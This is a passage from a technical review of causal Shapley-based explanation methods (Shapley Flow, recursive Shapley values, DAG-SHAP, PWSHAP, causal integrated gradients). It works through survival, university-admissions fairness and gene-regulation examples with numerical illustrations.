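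*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger study that compares ways of filling in missing features. Its 37 participants, who included professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews, each with one of eight kinds of Shapley explanation or with none. No kind reliably improved the accuracy of their decisions. Participants most often rated explanations clear when every missing feature was drawn separately, a method that ignores all correlations, even those among the missing features. Conditional explanations raised confidence the most, increasing the odds of a higher rating by 58 per cent compared with no explanation.

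Oliveira e Silva and colleagues left out causal values because they judged the required assumptions and computation unsuitable for systems that must respond within milliseconds. Their result is still a reason to be cautious about the argument from intuition. Even if people prefer the causal account of the two days at 13 degrees, it may make them more confident in their decisions without improving those decisions.

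## Survival prediction: crediting links of the causal graph instead of features

Blood pressure tends to rise with age, and a model that predicts survival may use both. Suppose pressure rises by 2 for each unit of age, and the model's risk score is f = age + 3 × pressure. When age rises by one unit, the score rises by 7, of which 1 comes directly from age and 6 from the resulting rise in pressure.

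As with season and temperature, the six shared points are part of both features' total effects, but a method that gives each feature a single score can count them only once. Marginal Shapley values assign 1 point to age and 6 to pressure, asymmetric values assign 7 and 0, and symmetric causal values assign 4 and 3.

Wang, Wiens and Lundberg (2021), in *Shapley Flow*, avoid the choice by crediting the links of the causal graph instead of its features:

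- age → score: 1
- age → pressure: 6
- pressure → score: 6

The credit on the link from a feature to the score is that feature's direct contribution. The credits on all the links leaving a feature add up to its total contribution, which is 7 for age and 6 for pressure.

### Passing new values through the graph

The algorithm compares a target case, whose prediction needs explaining, with a background case. In the example, age and pressure are both 0 in the background case and are 1 and 2 in the target case. At first every link carries its background value. The algorithm then updates the links as follows:

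1. Start at a feature that has no causes in the graph, and choose an order for its outgoing links.
2. Send the feature's new value along the first link. The variable at the other end recalculates its own value from whatever its incoming links now carry.
3. Follow that change onward, link by link, until it reaches the model's output. Only then go back and use the next link. Programmers call this a depth-first search.
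4. Each time a change reaches the output, credit the difference it makes to every link on the path it took.
5. Repeat for every possible order of the links, and average the credits.

If the link from age to pressure comes first, pressure rises to 2 and the score rises to 6, so both links on the path through pressure get a credit of 6. The direct link then raises the score from 6 to 7 and gets a credit of 1. The reverse order gives the same credits because the system is linear.

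The order matters when features interact. Take the function f = X × M from the background section, where X goes from 0 to 1 and moves M from 1 to 3. If the direct link goes first, it raises f from 0 to 1, and the path through M then adds 2. If the path through M goes first, it adds nothing, since X is still 0 in the product, and the direct link then adds 3. On average the direct link gets 2 and the path through M gets 1. The natural direct and indirect effects were 1 and 0, which left 2 units of the total change of 3 unassigned, and Shapley Flow divides those 2 units equally between the direct link and the path through M.

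Wang and colleagues suggest that link credits help a user reason about what would happen if a causal link broke. In the linear example, the credits give the exact effect, and cutting the link from age to pressure would lower the score by 6. With interactions, the credits are only a rough guide. Cutting the link from X to M would lower f by 2, from 3 to 1, although the link's credit is 1.

### Boundary consistency

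A cut divides the graph into an upstream part, which contains the original causes, and a downstream part, which contains the output. Wang and colleagues call each cut an explanation boundary, because a user can regard everything downstream of it as "the model". The age example has two cuts:

- Between the features and the program, the cut crosses age → score and pressure → score: 1 + 6 = 7.
- Just after age, it crosses age → score and age → pressure: 1 + 6 = 7.

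The first cut gives the marginal credits. The second includes in the model the biological process by which age affects blood pressure, so age gets all 7 points, as it does with asymmetric values. On this view, the two methods apply the same rule to different models.

Four axioms determine the credits:

- **Efficiency.** The credits on the links that cross any cut add up to the difference between the two predictions.
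- **Dummy.** A link that never changes the output gets zero.
- **Linearity.** Credits for weighted sums of models combine as Shapley values do.
- **Boundary consistency.** A link that crosses two different cuts gets the same credit from both.

The first three adapt Shapley's axioms, and averaging over orders builds in his rule of equal treatment. Wang and colleagues prove that Shapley Flow is the only method that satisfies all four.

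Boundary consistency is the new one, and it is why the method uses depth-first search. Suppose we allowed any order in which M changes before it passes its new value on. For f = X × M, this would add a third sequence, in which X changes M, then X changes the output directly, and only then does M's new value reach the output. The direct link adds 1 in this sequence, so its average over all three is (1 + 3 + 1)/3 = 5/3. But for someone who draws the cut just after X, M is inside the model and responds at once, so the third sequence doesn't exist and the direct link gets (1 + 3)/2 = 2. The credit for one link would then depend on how much of the model's interior the user had drawn. Depth-first search removes this discrepancy by following each change to the output before starting the next.

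It also follows from the axioms that the credit entering any variable equals the credit leaving it, hence the "flow" in the name.

### The nutrition survey

Wang and colleagues tested the method on the US National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey, using 18 demographic and laboratory measurements of 9,932 people to predict survival. They drew the causal graph by hand, placing age, race and sex first, then a poverty index, then the health measurements. They also added variables that group related measurements, such as "blood protein" for serum albumin and serum protein.

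The equations for the links were XGBoost models fitted to the data, each predicting one variable from its causes. These predictions are never exact, so every variable also has a noise node, an extra cause that accounts for the gap between its predicted and actual values. If a person's blood pressure is higher than predicted from their age and other causes, the noise node for blood pressure adds the excess.

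The first test used linear models, for which the right answers are easy to write down. Wang and colleagues defined a feature's true direct effect as its coefficient times its change from the background case. What they called its true "indirect" effect is the total effect. The comparison also included an artificial dataset from a random graph of ten variables. The average absolute errors over 1,000 test cases were:

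| Method | Survey, direct | Survey, indirect | Random graph, direct | Random graph, indirect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| Conditional | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Asymmetric | 1.5 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Shapley Flow | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The row of zeros mainly confirms that the program computes what it should, because the ground truth matches the method's own definition. In a linear model, the credit on a feature's link to the output is the feature's coefficient times its change, and the credits on all its outgoing links add up to its total effect. The other methods give one number per feature, which the test compares with two different targets, so they could not match both unless the targets happened to be equal.

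### A forty-year-old for whom age looks protective

The second test used a non-linear model. One example compares a person aged 40 with a background person aged 35. Credits are measured in log hazard, so a positive number means a higher predicted risk of death. Age receives a credit of 0.1 with marginal values, 0.16 with asymmetric values and −0.26 with conditional values.

The first two differ because age also acts through blood pressure, which marginal values ignore. The negative value is harder to understand, since mortality rises with age in the survey data. Wang and colleagues trace it to the orders in which another measurement, such as serum magnesium, becomes known before age. This person's magnesium level is 1.19, and people with that level are on average older than 40, so the conditional method predicts a higher risk once magnesium is known. The predicted risk falls when the person's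 age of 40 is added, and age gets credit for the reduction. Magnesium gets 0.2 under this method and 0.02 under the other two.

This could be partly because the background person is 35, while the conditional method fills in unknown ages from the whole survey. A sample of 100 people from the survey had an average age of 50, so almost any measurement would suggest someone older than 40. However, the sign also flips when Wang and colleagues use those 100 people as the background and explain the prediction for a woman of 51. Age gets −0.07 from marginal values, −0.08 from asymmetric values and +0.23 from conditional values. Her systolic blood pressure of 118 suggests a younger person, so adding her actual age raises the predicted risk.

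The first person's −0.26 thus reflects how much learning their age lowered the predicted risk of death, and is not evidence that being 40 instead of 35 is protective.

Asymmetric values can hide a feature's contribution, as they do for serum protein in the first example. Serum protein gets −0.09 under marginal values but 0 under asymmetric values, because its cause in the graph, "blood protein", gets −0.08 instead. Wang and colleagues added "blood protein" to group two measurements, so the zero partly results from how they drew the graph. Shapley Flow keeps the direct link from serum protein visible. It can also reveal offsetting effects. In census data on income, averaged over 1,000 people, age and sex each had direct and indirect contributions with opposite signs.

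These results depend on the causal graph. Wang and colleagues call their graph an "oversimplification" meant only for illustration, and say that the relationship between race and measurements such as blood protein is far more complex. The study therefore shows how the choice of method can change an explanation, but is not good evidence about why people in the survey died.

### Dividing the credit from the top down

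*Flow-based Attribution in Graphical Models* (Singal, Michailidis and Ng, 2021), published the same year, introduced a second link-based method called recursive Shapley values. The method first divides the change in the output among the original causes. It then divides each variable's credit among its outgoing links by calculating how much credit the variable would have received if some of those links had not passed on the change. *Axiomatic effect propagation in structural causal models* (Singal and Michailidis, 2024) extends the method to systems with noise.

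In the age example, age first gets all 7 points. Without its link to pressure it would have got 1, so that link gets 6, and without its direct link it would have got 6, so that link gets 1. Pressure has only one outgoing link, which therefore gets all 6 of pressure's points. These credits match those from Shapley Flow. Singal and Michailidis prove that in any linear system their credits reduce to path coefficients, which the geneticist Sewall Wright introduced in 1918. To calculate them, one multiplies the strengths of the links along each path and adds up the products.

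They also prove uniqueness, but from different axioms, which require that credit is conserved at every variable, equivalent links get equal credit, redundant links get none, and the credits are linear. In the simplest case with an interaction, X2 copies X1, the output is X1 × X2, and X1 goes from 0 to 1. The natural direct and indirect effects are then both zero, while the recursive method and Shapley Flow both give each path 1/2.

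The two methods can disagree in larger graphs. Suppose two causes each add 1 to a variable Z that starts at 0, U and V both copy Z, and the output is U² × V. The output rises from 0 to 8. Shapley Flow follows the first increase in Z to the output before it starts on the second, and credits the path through U with 5 and the path through V with 3. The recursive method compares each link's final value with its background value. Since the output stays at 0 unless both links pass on the change, they count as equivalent and get 4 each. If a single cause had raised Z by 2, Shapley Flow would also have given 4 and 4. Its credits can depend on whether a change arrives in one step or two, even when the end result is the same. Each method is unique given its axioms, so a user still has to decide which axioms to accept.

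The recursion also takes a lot of computation. With n variables, the exact calculation can require on the order of 2 to the power n² terms, so Singal and Michailidis estimate it by random sampling. For one link in a graph with three layers of seven variables, 100 samples took about 10 seconds. With five layers and 900 samples, one link took about seven hours.

### DAG-SHAP and a feature's own contribution

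In their 2026 paper, Sun and colleagues object to both methods and introduce another way to credit links, DAG-SHAP. ("DAG" stands for directed acyclic graph, a graph of arrows without loops.) DAG-SHAP intervenes on one link at a time, fixing the value the link carries and leaving the other links unchanged. An order is valid if every link into a variable comes before every link out of it. Unlike Shapley Flow, the method counts each point of the prediction only once.

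Suppose a person's age is 1 unit above average and their pressure is 5 above average, where their age would predict only 2. The score is then 1 + 3 × 5 = 16 points above average. DAG-SHAP credits the links as follows:

- age → score: 1
- age → pressure: 6, for the 2 units of pressure that age accounts for
- pressure → score: 9, for the other 3 units

Age gets 7 and pressure gets 9, for a total of 16. In Shapley Flow, the link from pressure to the score carries 15, so the features' outgoing links add up to 7 + 15 = 22. Sun and colleagues list this as a failure of efficiency. The sum exceeds the prediction only because 6 points pass through two links and are counted twice. Shapley Flow guarantees a correct total for each cut, but a user who wants one score per feature needs a different rule.

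Their other criticism is that in Shapley Flow and recursive Shapley values, only the original causes contribute anything of their own, and a variable in the middle of the graph just passes on what it receives from its causes. This overlooks the noise nodes. In the example, the noise node for pressure would send 9 points into pressure, the same amount DAG-SHAP gives it. Wang and colleagues gave every variable a noise node in the nutrition study.

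DAG-SHAP improves on asymmetric values because it can place a cause's direct link after the links of its effects, and so credit the cause for its joint contribution with them. The improvement is only partial in the exclusive-or example with a zero-strength arrow from x1 to x2. Asymmetric values gave 0 and 1/2 there instead of 1/4 each, while DAG-SHAP gives 1/6 and 1/3, because x2's link to the output comes last in two of the three valid orders. Shapley Flow with noise nodes still gives 1/4 each, since x2's noise node is an original cause and can go before or after x1.

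Sun and colleagues compared DAG-SHAP with four feature-based methods. In their artificial dataset, X1 and X2 both influence X3 and X4, and the outcome is X1 × X3 + X2 × X4. With a neural network as the model, the average errors were:

| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| DAG-SHAP | 6.84 |
| Marginal | 19.80 |
| Conditional | 31.02 |
| Symmetric causal | 58.75 |
| Asymmetric | 78.92 |

DAG-SHAP also had the smallest error on census data (0.12, against 0.21 for the next best method) and on a dataset of young men's wages (0.08 against 0.27). It still performed best when XGBoost replaced the neural network.

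The benchmark favours the method, though. To obtain the "correct" scores, Sun and colleagues replaced each cause that had several outgoing links with one copy per link, computed asymmetric causal Shapley values for the copies, and added them up. Setting one copy and leaving the others alone is the same as intervening on one link, so the benchmark builds in the idea it is supposed to test. The experiments show that the sampling procedure comes close to its target and that the choice of method makes a large difference when features interact, but not that the target is the right one. Sun and colleagues also left Shapley Flow and recursive Shapley values out of the experiments, arguing that every feature in their data has a contribution of its own. Adding noise nodes would have made the comparison fair and informative.

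### Counterfactual Shapley values

Lee, Plecko and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Explanations through Counterfactual Variable Attributions*, go back to one score per feature, but change the question. They ask what would have happened in this particular case if some of its features had been different. The natural total effect of a set of features S is

NTE(S) = Y − Y(S set to the values of a randomly drawn other case)

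averaged over the other cases and over everything unobserved that is consistent with this one. The rest of the case keeps its own noise, and features outside S respond to the change. The generalized direct effect of a feature X is what it adds to such a set:

GDE(X given S) = NTE(S and X) − NTE(S)

The counterfactual Shapley value is the average of this over all orders of the features. In the first age example, with the background case as the only alternative, NTE is 7 for age, 6 for pressure and 7 for both together. Age contributes 7 if it comes first and 1 if it comes second, so it gets 4, while pressure gets 3. These are the same as the symmetric causal values, so the six shared points are still divided between age and pressure. The name "direct" can mislead here, because the 7 that age contributes when it comes first includes all of its effect through pressure.

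Interventional and counterfactual Shapley values differ when a feature matters in general but could not have mattered in the case at hand. Lee and colleagues showed this with pictures of coloured digits in which every zero is white, so changing the hue of a zero changes nothing. For an ordinary classifier, interventional values still gave hue some credit for zeros, because they average over all the pictures, while the bounds on the counterfactual values always included 0. For a second classifier that received the pictures only in greyscale, both methods correctly gave hue no credit. Conditional values did not distinguish between the two classifiers.

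Lee and colleagues point out that methods that credit links or paths assume there are no hidden common causes. Shapley Flow's noise nodes, for example, are independent of one another. If diet affected both blood pressure and serum magnesium, and the survey had not recorded it, the graph could not represent it. The definition of counterfactual values allows for such causes, but the values are much harder to obtain. Lee and colleagues prove that, for binary variables, observational data alone give no information about these values, because the same data are compatible with both the lowest and the highest possible value for any feature. The bounds in the digit experiment came from interventional data, which a survey of people's health cannot supply.

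## University admissions: separating the routes by which a sensitive attribute acts

In 1975, an analysis of applications to the University of California, Berkeley, found that the university admitted men at a higher rate than women. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2022) puts the gap at 14 percentage points. Admissions staff may have preferred men, but the same gap could arise if staff treated everyone alike and women applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants.

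In the United States and the European Union, the doctrine of disparate treatment forbids using a protected attribute, such as sex or race, in the decision itself. The doctrine of disparate impact covers rules that look neutral but disadvantage a protected group, although an institution can defend such a rule by showing that it serves a legitimate need. Plečko and Bareinboim link disparate treatment to direct effects. For disparate impact, they ask how much of a gap comes from routes that a legitimate need does not justify. Zhang and Bareinboim (2018) note in *Fairness in Decision-Making* that some people regard equal treatment as the only valid aim of anti-discrimination law. On that view, even a large gap is not discrimination if it runs entirely through department choice.

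### Splitting an admissions gap

Suppose that department A admits 60 per cent of its applicants and department B admits 20 per cent, regardless of sex. Three quarters of men apply to A and a quarter to B, while women do the reverse. The overall admission rates are then:

- Men: 0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 20 = 50%
- Women: 0.25 × 60 + 0.75 × 20 = 30%

The 20-point gap is wholly indirect, since women would also have a rate of 50 per cent if they chose departments as men do.

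Suppose women's admission rate were 5 points lower in each department, at 55 and 15 per cent. Their overall rate would fall to 25 per cent, and the gap would grow to 25 points. The direct effect is 5 points, the difference between men's and women's admission rates within each department. The other 20 points are still indirect, because men are 50 points more likely to choose A, and A's admission rate is 40 points higher than the other department's (0.5 × 40 = 20).

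The split is less clear if the departments treat women differently from each other. Suppose A lowers women's chances by 10 points, B doesn't lower them at all, and the overall gap is 22.5 points. The direct effect is 2.5 points when averaged over the departments women chose, and 7.5 points when averaged over those men chose. The indirect effect is 20 points in the first case and 15 in the second. A court would need the 2.5-point figure to find out how many of the actual female applicants lost a place through unequal treatment.

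The overall gap in admission rates doesn't show how much of it is direct and how much comes through department choice. Plečko and Bareinboim reproduce Berkeley's 14-point gap with a simplified model that has two departments and no direct effect. In the model, men are 20 percentage points more likely than women to choose the department that admits more of its applicants, and its admission rate is 70 points above the other's (0.2 × 70 = 14). A model in which men and women choose departments at the same rates, but women are directly penalized by 14 points, would produce the same gap.

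With several mediators, even a correct indirect effect may combine acceptable and unacceptable routes. A path-specific effect measures the change that travels along a chosen route while the other routes stay at their reference values. Suppose staff also recommend men more often than women. Write D for department, R for referral, 0 for women and 1 for men. The effect through referrals alone is

E[Y(0, D(0), R(1))] − E[Y(0, D(0), R(0))]

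This gives women the referrals they would have received as men, but leaves their sex and department choices unchanged.

### A test for unapproved routes

Frye and colleagues test for "unresolved discrimination", which means influence from a sensitive attribute along any route the auditor has not approved. The auditor first lists the resolving variables. These can legitimately affect the decision even when the sensitive attribute affects them, as with department choice here.

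The test uses asymmetric Shapley values, which average over only selected orders of the features. In these orders, every resolving variable comes before any sensitive attribute, so department comes before sex, even though sex influences the choice of department. Sex then gets credit only for what it adds to the prediction once the department is known. A nonzero score means that sex carries further information about the prediction, either directly or through a mediator missing from the auditor's list.

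Frye and colleagues tried this on two simulated datasets that recorded sex, department, test score and admission. In the "fair" data, 62 per cent of men and 38 per cent of women got in, purely because more women applied to the more competitive department. In the "unfair" data, the rates were 64 and 36 per cent, and admission also depended on unrecorded referrals, which two thirds of men and one third of women had. (The equations printed in their appendix would favour women, but swapping the two department codes gives the reported 62 and 38 per cent.)

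A neural network trained on each dataset reached about 73 per cent accuracy. Ordinary Shapley values for sex were nonzero in both cases and did not distinguish the fair data from the unfair data. The asymmetric value for sex was approximately zero for the fair data and clearly positive for the unfair data. The second network's inputs did not include referrals, but sex helped predict who had one.

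The size of the score is hard to interpret because it measures a gain in accuracy. In the example with a 5-point penalty in each department, suppose equal numbers of men and women apply, the model gives each applicant the true chance of admission, and we measure accuracy by drawing each decision at random with the predicted probability. Knowing applicants' sex as well as their department then improves accuracy by only 0.09 percentage points. An auditor could easily dismiss this as noise, even though one woman in twenty loses a place because of the penalty.

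Scores for individual applicants are easier to interpret. Department A's average admission rate is 58.75 per cent. Revealing an applicant's sex lowers the prediction by 3.75 points for a woman and raises it by 1.25 points for a man. The change is smaller for a man because three quarters of the applicants are men, which puts the average closer to the men's rate.

### PWSHAP: from Shapley values to paths

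Ter-Minassian, Clivio and colleagues (2023), in *PWSHAP*, correct for this imbalance and then separate the paths. The user draws a causal graph and picks one binary attribute, T, which could be sex or a medical treatment. The effect along the path through a given mediator takes three steps:

1. Calculate how much the expected prediction changes when T becomes known after all the other features. Repeat this with the mediator left unknown, drawing its value conditionally on the known features.
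2. Divide each change by its propensity weight, t − P(T = 1 | the other known features), where t is the person's own value of T.
3. Subtract the second result from the first.

Let T be 1 for men and 0 for women. For a woman applying to department A, the weight is 0 − 0.75 = −0.75, and dividing the change of −3.75 points by this weight gives the 5-point penalty. For a man, the weight is 1 − 0.75 = 0.25, and 1.25 / 0.25 gives the same penalty. When the department is unknown, the woman's expected chance is 25 per cent, against an average of 37.5. The change is then −12.5 points and the weight is −0.5, so the result is 25 points, the whole gap between men and women.

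The path effect through department is therefore 5 − 25 = −20. Its sign is opposite to that of the ordinary indirect effect because the method takes the effect with the department fixed and subtracts the effect with the department free to vary. Ter-Minassian and colleagues describe specifying a mediator as "activating" its path, but in this example fixing the department blocks the path. Readers who take the sign at face value could conclude that department choice helps women.

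They simulated admissions data in which sex affected admission through department choice alone, through both department choice and exam results, or through neither. The scores below are averages over each test set, in absolute value and divided by the standard deviation of the outcome:

| True mediators | PWSHAP, exam | PWSHAP, department | Causal Shapley, indirect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.056 | 0.041 | 0.033 |
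| Department | 0.059 | 0.715 | 0.091 |
| Both | 0.948 | 0.354 | 0.089 |

PWSHAP identifies the active mediators, which a single indirect score can't do. The low scores for causal Shapley values are less informative because these values are positive for one sex and negative for the other. In an additive model, they cancel if they are averaged before the absolute value is taken.

A second experiment tested whether a dishonest developer could hide a model's discrimination from an audit. Sex almost completely determined department choice, and the developer's model discriminated on realistic applications but behaved fairly on combinations of sex and department that rarely occur. Marginal Shapley values, which use such combinations, made the model look fairer than it was. Conditional Shapley values and the overall PWSHAP effect of sex still revealed the discrimination. However, the PWSHAP effect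 through department didn't match its theoretical value for the openly unfair model. Ter-Minassian and colleagues attribute the mismatch to imprecise estimates of the conditional distributions and division by very small weights.

They also explained a prediction from census data for a divorced, white, 38-year-old manager whom the model gave a 53 per cent chance of earning over $50,000. Specifying marital status raised the estimated effect of being white by 0.361, while the direct and indirect causal Shapley values were both close to zero. The graph is a weak point because it implies that marital status is independent of "relationship", a feature with values such as "husband". Frye and colleagues found the two tightly correlated in the same census data, and PWSHAP requires the graph to match the dependencies in the data.

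PWSHAP's numbers depend on which features the graph connects, but not on the direction of the arrows. Ter-Minassian and colleagues consider this a strength, since experts who disagree about the causes can interpret the same number in different ways. But a causal interpretation is only as reliable as the graph it is based on. If the variable treated as a mediator is really a confounder, the number stays the same but does not describe an effect of T.

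### Gaps that no causal route explains

Sex has no causes in the admissions graph, so every route from sex to admission starts with an effect of sex. Other attributes can share a cause with the outcome. Zhang and Bareinboim imagine a company that hires only people with more education, in a society where education makes people less religious. In their simulation, the company hires every non-believer and no believer, yet the total effect of belief on hiring is approximately zero, because changing applicants' beliefs would not change their education. Zhang and Bareinboim call the part of a gap that comes from a shared cause spurious.

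Their decomposition moves from the admission or hiring rate of a baseline group, x0, to that of another group, x1, in three steps. W(x) stands for the mediators as they would be under x:

- Spurious: P(Y(x0) | x1) − P(Y | x0)
- Indirect: P(Y(x0, W(x1)) | x1) − P(Y(x0) | x1)
- Direct: P(Y | x1) − P(Y(x0, W(x1)) | x1)

The first step measures the spurious part by comparing the x0 and x1 groups with everyone's attribute set to x0. The second measures the indirect part by giving the x1 group the mediators it would have under x1, and the third measures the direct part by changing that group's attribute itself to x1. Each step starts where the previous one ended, so the three parts always add up to the gap. In one simulated example, a gap of 35.2 points was made up of 23.1 spurious, 4.6 indirect and 7.5 direct.

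A gap of zero doesn't rule out discrimination. In another simulation by Zhang and Bareinboim, the groups' hiring rates differed by less than a percentage point, although the direct and indirect effects were each about 80 points in size. The *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (2020) gives a hiring example with a direct effect of −1/6, against women, and a spurious effect of +1/6, in their favour. Plečko and Bareinboim prove that training a model to have no gap is almost never enough to control the separate effects.

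In a simpler version of the method, the analyst sorts the variables into four groups (the protected attribute, confounders, mediators and the outcome) and doesn't need to know how the variables within each group affect one another. *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* (2026) automates the analysis and applies it to census data on income, attributing about 16 points of a 19-point gap between men and women to the direct effect of sex. That figure includes any effect through mediators that the graph leaves out, so it doesn't show that employers paid women less for the same work.

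*Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same three effects to text written by language models. According to *Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026), continuous attributes such as age are harder to handle because they have infinitely many pairs of values to compare.

### Who decides which routes are legitimate

These methods can all measure the influence along a route, but they can't determine whether the route is acceptable. Frye and colleagues say that may depend on the law, company policy or a team's moral views. This judgment can decide the result of their test, since the "unfair" dataset would pass if the university recorded referrals and the auditor accepted them as a resolving variable.

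Department choice may result from discrimination. In the Berkeley model of Plečko and Bareinboim, societal pressures make women less likely to apply to science departments. In the first example, if school counsellors who steer girls away from department A accounted for 30 of the 50 points by which men and women differ in choosing it, steering would account for 12 of the 20 points in the admissions gap (0.3 × 40). An auditor could treat steering as a separate path, but only with data on what happened at school. The university might reply that it isn't responsible for the counsellors.

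The university is responsible for the number of places, however. If it cut places in department B because women preferred that department, both sexes would still have equal chances within each department, and a test that treats department choice as an acceptable route would not detect the problem. This seems to me the test's most serious limitation, because accepting a mediator also means accepting whatever the institution does with it.

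### Hidden causes of department choice and admission

An unrecorded common cause of the mediator and the outcome can also make the split wrong. Suppose that half of the men and half of the women are well prepared, but the data don't record preparation. All the well-prepared men and half of the other men apply to department A, as do half of the well-prepared women and none of the other women. Women again face a 5-point penalty throughout:

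| Applicants | Department A | Department B |
|---|---|---|
| Well-prepared men | 70% | 30% |
| Other men | 55% | 15% |
| Well-prepared women | 65% | 25% |
| Other women | 50% | 10% |

Women in each department are better prepared on average than the men there, which exactly offsets the penalty. Department A admits 65 per cent of both sexes, and B admits 15 per cent of both. An analyst without data on preparation would conclude that the 25-point gap is wholly indirect, although 5 points of it are direct. Sex and preparation both affect department choice, which makes it a collider, so the two correlate among people who chose the same department.

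The four-group method assumes that no hidden cause links the groups. Without that assumption, Zhang and Bareinboim's method needs quantities that may require special experiments to estimate. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) instead looks for the range of values compatible with the available data. *Fair Enough?* (2023) explains that questions about narrower groups or single individuals are more likely to need extra assumptions.

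We can measure the direct effect in a computer model by changing only the sex field and rerunning the model, and hidden preparation doesn't bias that comparison. But a model trained on the sex, department and admission decisions in this example would learn that sex makes no difference within a department. The check would correctly find no direct effect in the model, even though the admissions committee that produced the training data had penalised every woman who applied.

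## Gene regulation: attribution with thousands of inputs and an uncertain graph

The admissions examples had only a few variables. A model that takes gene activity as input can have thousands. Nobody has a complete causal graph of how these variables affect one another, but parts of it are well established. Transcription factors are proteins that switch genes on or off, and biologists have catalogued many of the genes each one regulates, called its targets.

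A transcription factor acts through its target genes. Suppose a neural network predicts from gene activity whether a cell has responded to a drug. The targets often give the clearest signal, so the network relies on them, and ordinary attribution ranks them above the transcription factor that controls them. But a biologist who wants to know what drives the response needs to find the transcription factor. The causal Shapley values of Heskes and colleagues would give it some of the credit, but they take far too long to compute for thousands of genes. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (Michiels, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) adapts a faster method, integrated gradients, to use the causal graph.

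### Routing the path along the graph

The faster method, integrated gradients, compares the case of interest with a baseline, such as a cell in which every gene has a value of zero. It moves all the inputs together in a straight line from their baseline values to their actual values, in perhaps 100 small steps. At each step, it multiplies the change in each input by the model's slope for that input, which is how fast the output changes when only that input changes. Adding up these products gives the input's attribution:

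Rᵢ = ∫ (∂F/∂xᵢ) · (dxᵢ/dα) dα

Here F is the model, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual case. The attributions add up to the difference between the model's outputs at these two points.

Causal integrated gradients follows the same line, but splits each input's movement into a part that its causes explain and a residual that they don't. If gene x₁ regulates gene x₂, the chain rule gives

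dx₂/dα = ∂x₂/∂α + (∂x₂/∂x₁) · (dx₁/dα)

The first term on the right is the residual movement, for which x₂ keeps the credit. The second is the movement that x₁ passes on, and x₁ gets the credit for it. With more genes, the attribution of gene i is the sum of two parts:

Direct: ∫ (∂F/∂xᵢ) · (∂xᵢ/∂α) dα

Indirect: Σⱼ ∫ (∂F/∂xⱼ) · (∂xⱼ/∂xᵢ) · (dxᵢ/dα) dα, over the genes j that i regulates

Suppose the model reads only the target, F = x₂, and the target follows its regulator as x₂ = 0.8 × x₁ + residual. In one cell, x₁ = 10 and x₂ = 9, and the baseline is zero for both. The regulator accounts for 8 of the target's 9 units, which leaves a residual of 1. Three methods divide the 9 points as follows:

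| Method | x₁ (regulator) | x₂ (target) |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0 | 9 |
| Symmetric causal Shapley values | 4 | 5 |
| Causal integrated gradients | 8 | 1 |

Like causal Shapley values, the new method credits an input that the program never reads (the bike-rental section discusses this choice). But it gives all 8 shared points to the upstream cause, as asymmetric Shapley values would, rather than splitting them.

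If x₁ determined x₂ completely, x₂ would receive no attribution, even in a model that relied on both genes equally. Michiels and colleagues consider this correct, because x₂ then adds nothing of its own. That makes sense when searching for the origin of a response, but it could mislead someone choosing a drug target, since blocking x₂ would still change the output. Michiels and colleagues acknowledge that the method may give too little weight to genes in the middle of the graph.

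The calculation depends on how each gene responds to its regulators, so a second model, the surrogate, learns to predict every gene from its parents in the graph. Michiels and colleagues fit one curve per arrow and add the curves up. This is fast because the surrogate stores only the arrows that exist, but representing two transcription factors that work only in combination would require a more flexible surrogate.

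The formula above also follows indirect effects for only one step. Suppose a third gene, x₃, copies x₂, and the model uses only x₃. The one-step formula gives all 9 points to x₂ and none to x₁, because x₁ doesn't regulate x₃ directly. An extended version follows two steps and gives 8 points to x₁ and 1 to x₂. In a longer chain, credit for effects from further up goes to the gene two steps above the one the model uses. The formula can be extended to any number of steps, but the software supports only two.

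### Synthetic data and simulated cells

Michiels and colleagues first generated random causal graphs with 100 to 1,000 features and trained a linear model to predict an outcome that depended on a fifth of them. Because they knew every equation, they could use do-calculus, Pearl's rules for calculating the effects of interventions, to find how much the expected prediction would change if a feature were changed from its baseline value to its actual value. They then ranked the features by this effect and compared that ranking with each method's.

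Causal integrated gradients, the new method, ranked root features (those with no causes in the graph) almost perfectly. Causal Shapley values were slightly less accurate, while conditional Shapley values and ordinary integrated gradients did much worse. Causal integrated gradients also ran in minutes, while causal Shapley values took hours. Some of the small difference in accuracy between these two methods may be sampling error, because the Shapley estimates used only 10 random orders of the features, and 4 in graphs with 464 or more features.

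Root features are also the easiest case for a method that assigns credit to upstream features. In the two-gene example, setting the target x₂ to 9 changes the output by 9, while setting its regulator x₁ to 10 changes it by 8. Do-calculus therefore ranks the target first, but causal integrated gradients ranks the regulator first. Causal integrated gradients still outperformed the other methods when Michiels and colleagues included all the features, but its high score for a root is better evidence that the root's effect is large than its low score for a target is that the target's effect is small.

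The second test used 10,000 cells generated by Dyngen, a program that simulates gene regulation in single cells. The simulation included 48 transcription factors, 2,000 target genes and 500 housekeeping genes that play no part in the process under study. A neural network was trained to predict how far each cell had progressed in its development. Causal integrated gradients scored 97.8 for finding the transcription factors that drive this development, on a scale where a random ranking of the genes scores 0 and a perfect one scores 100. It beat seven established methods, the best of which was a version of SHAP that groups correlated genes. Michiels and colleagues left out causal and conditional Shapley values because they would have taken too long.

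The method had an advantage over the established ones because it was given the true graph, in which the important transcription factors sit at the top. To check whether it was only ranking genes by their position in the graph, Michiels and colleagues tested it on six transitions between cell states, each driven by different transcription factors. The method ranked the right factors significantly above other genes in all six. DeepSHAP, a fast approximation of Shapley values for neural networks, did so in two, and integrated gradients in none. The graph was the same for every cell, so it can't explain these differences by itself. Comparing the method with a ranking by graph position alone would also have been useful.

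The running times, on a server with two graphics processors, were:

| Data | Surrogate and steps tracked | Fitting the surrogate | Explaining the test cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated cells | Straight lines, one step | 130 seconds | 175 seconds |
| Simulated cells | Curves, two steps | 21 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Interferon data | Curves, two steps | 1.8 hours | 2.0 hours |

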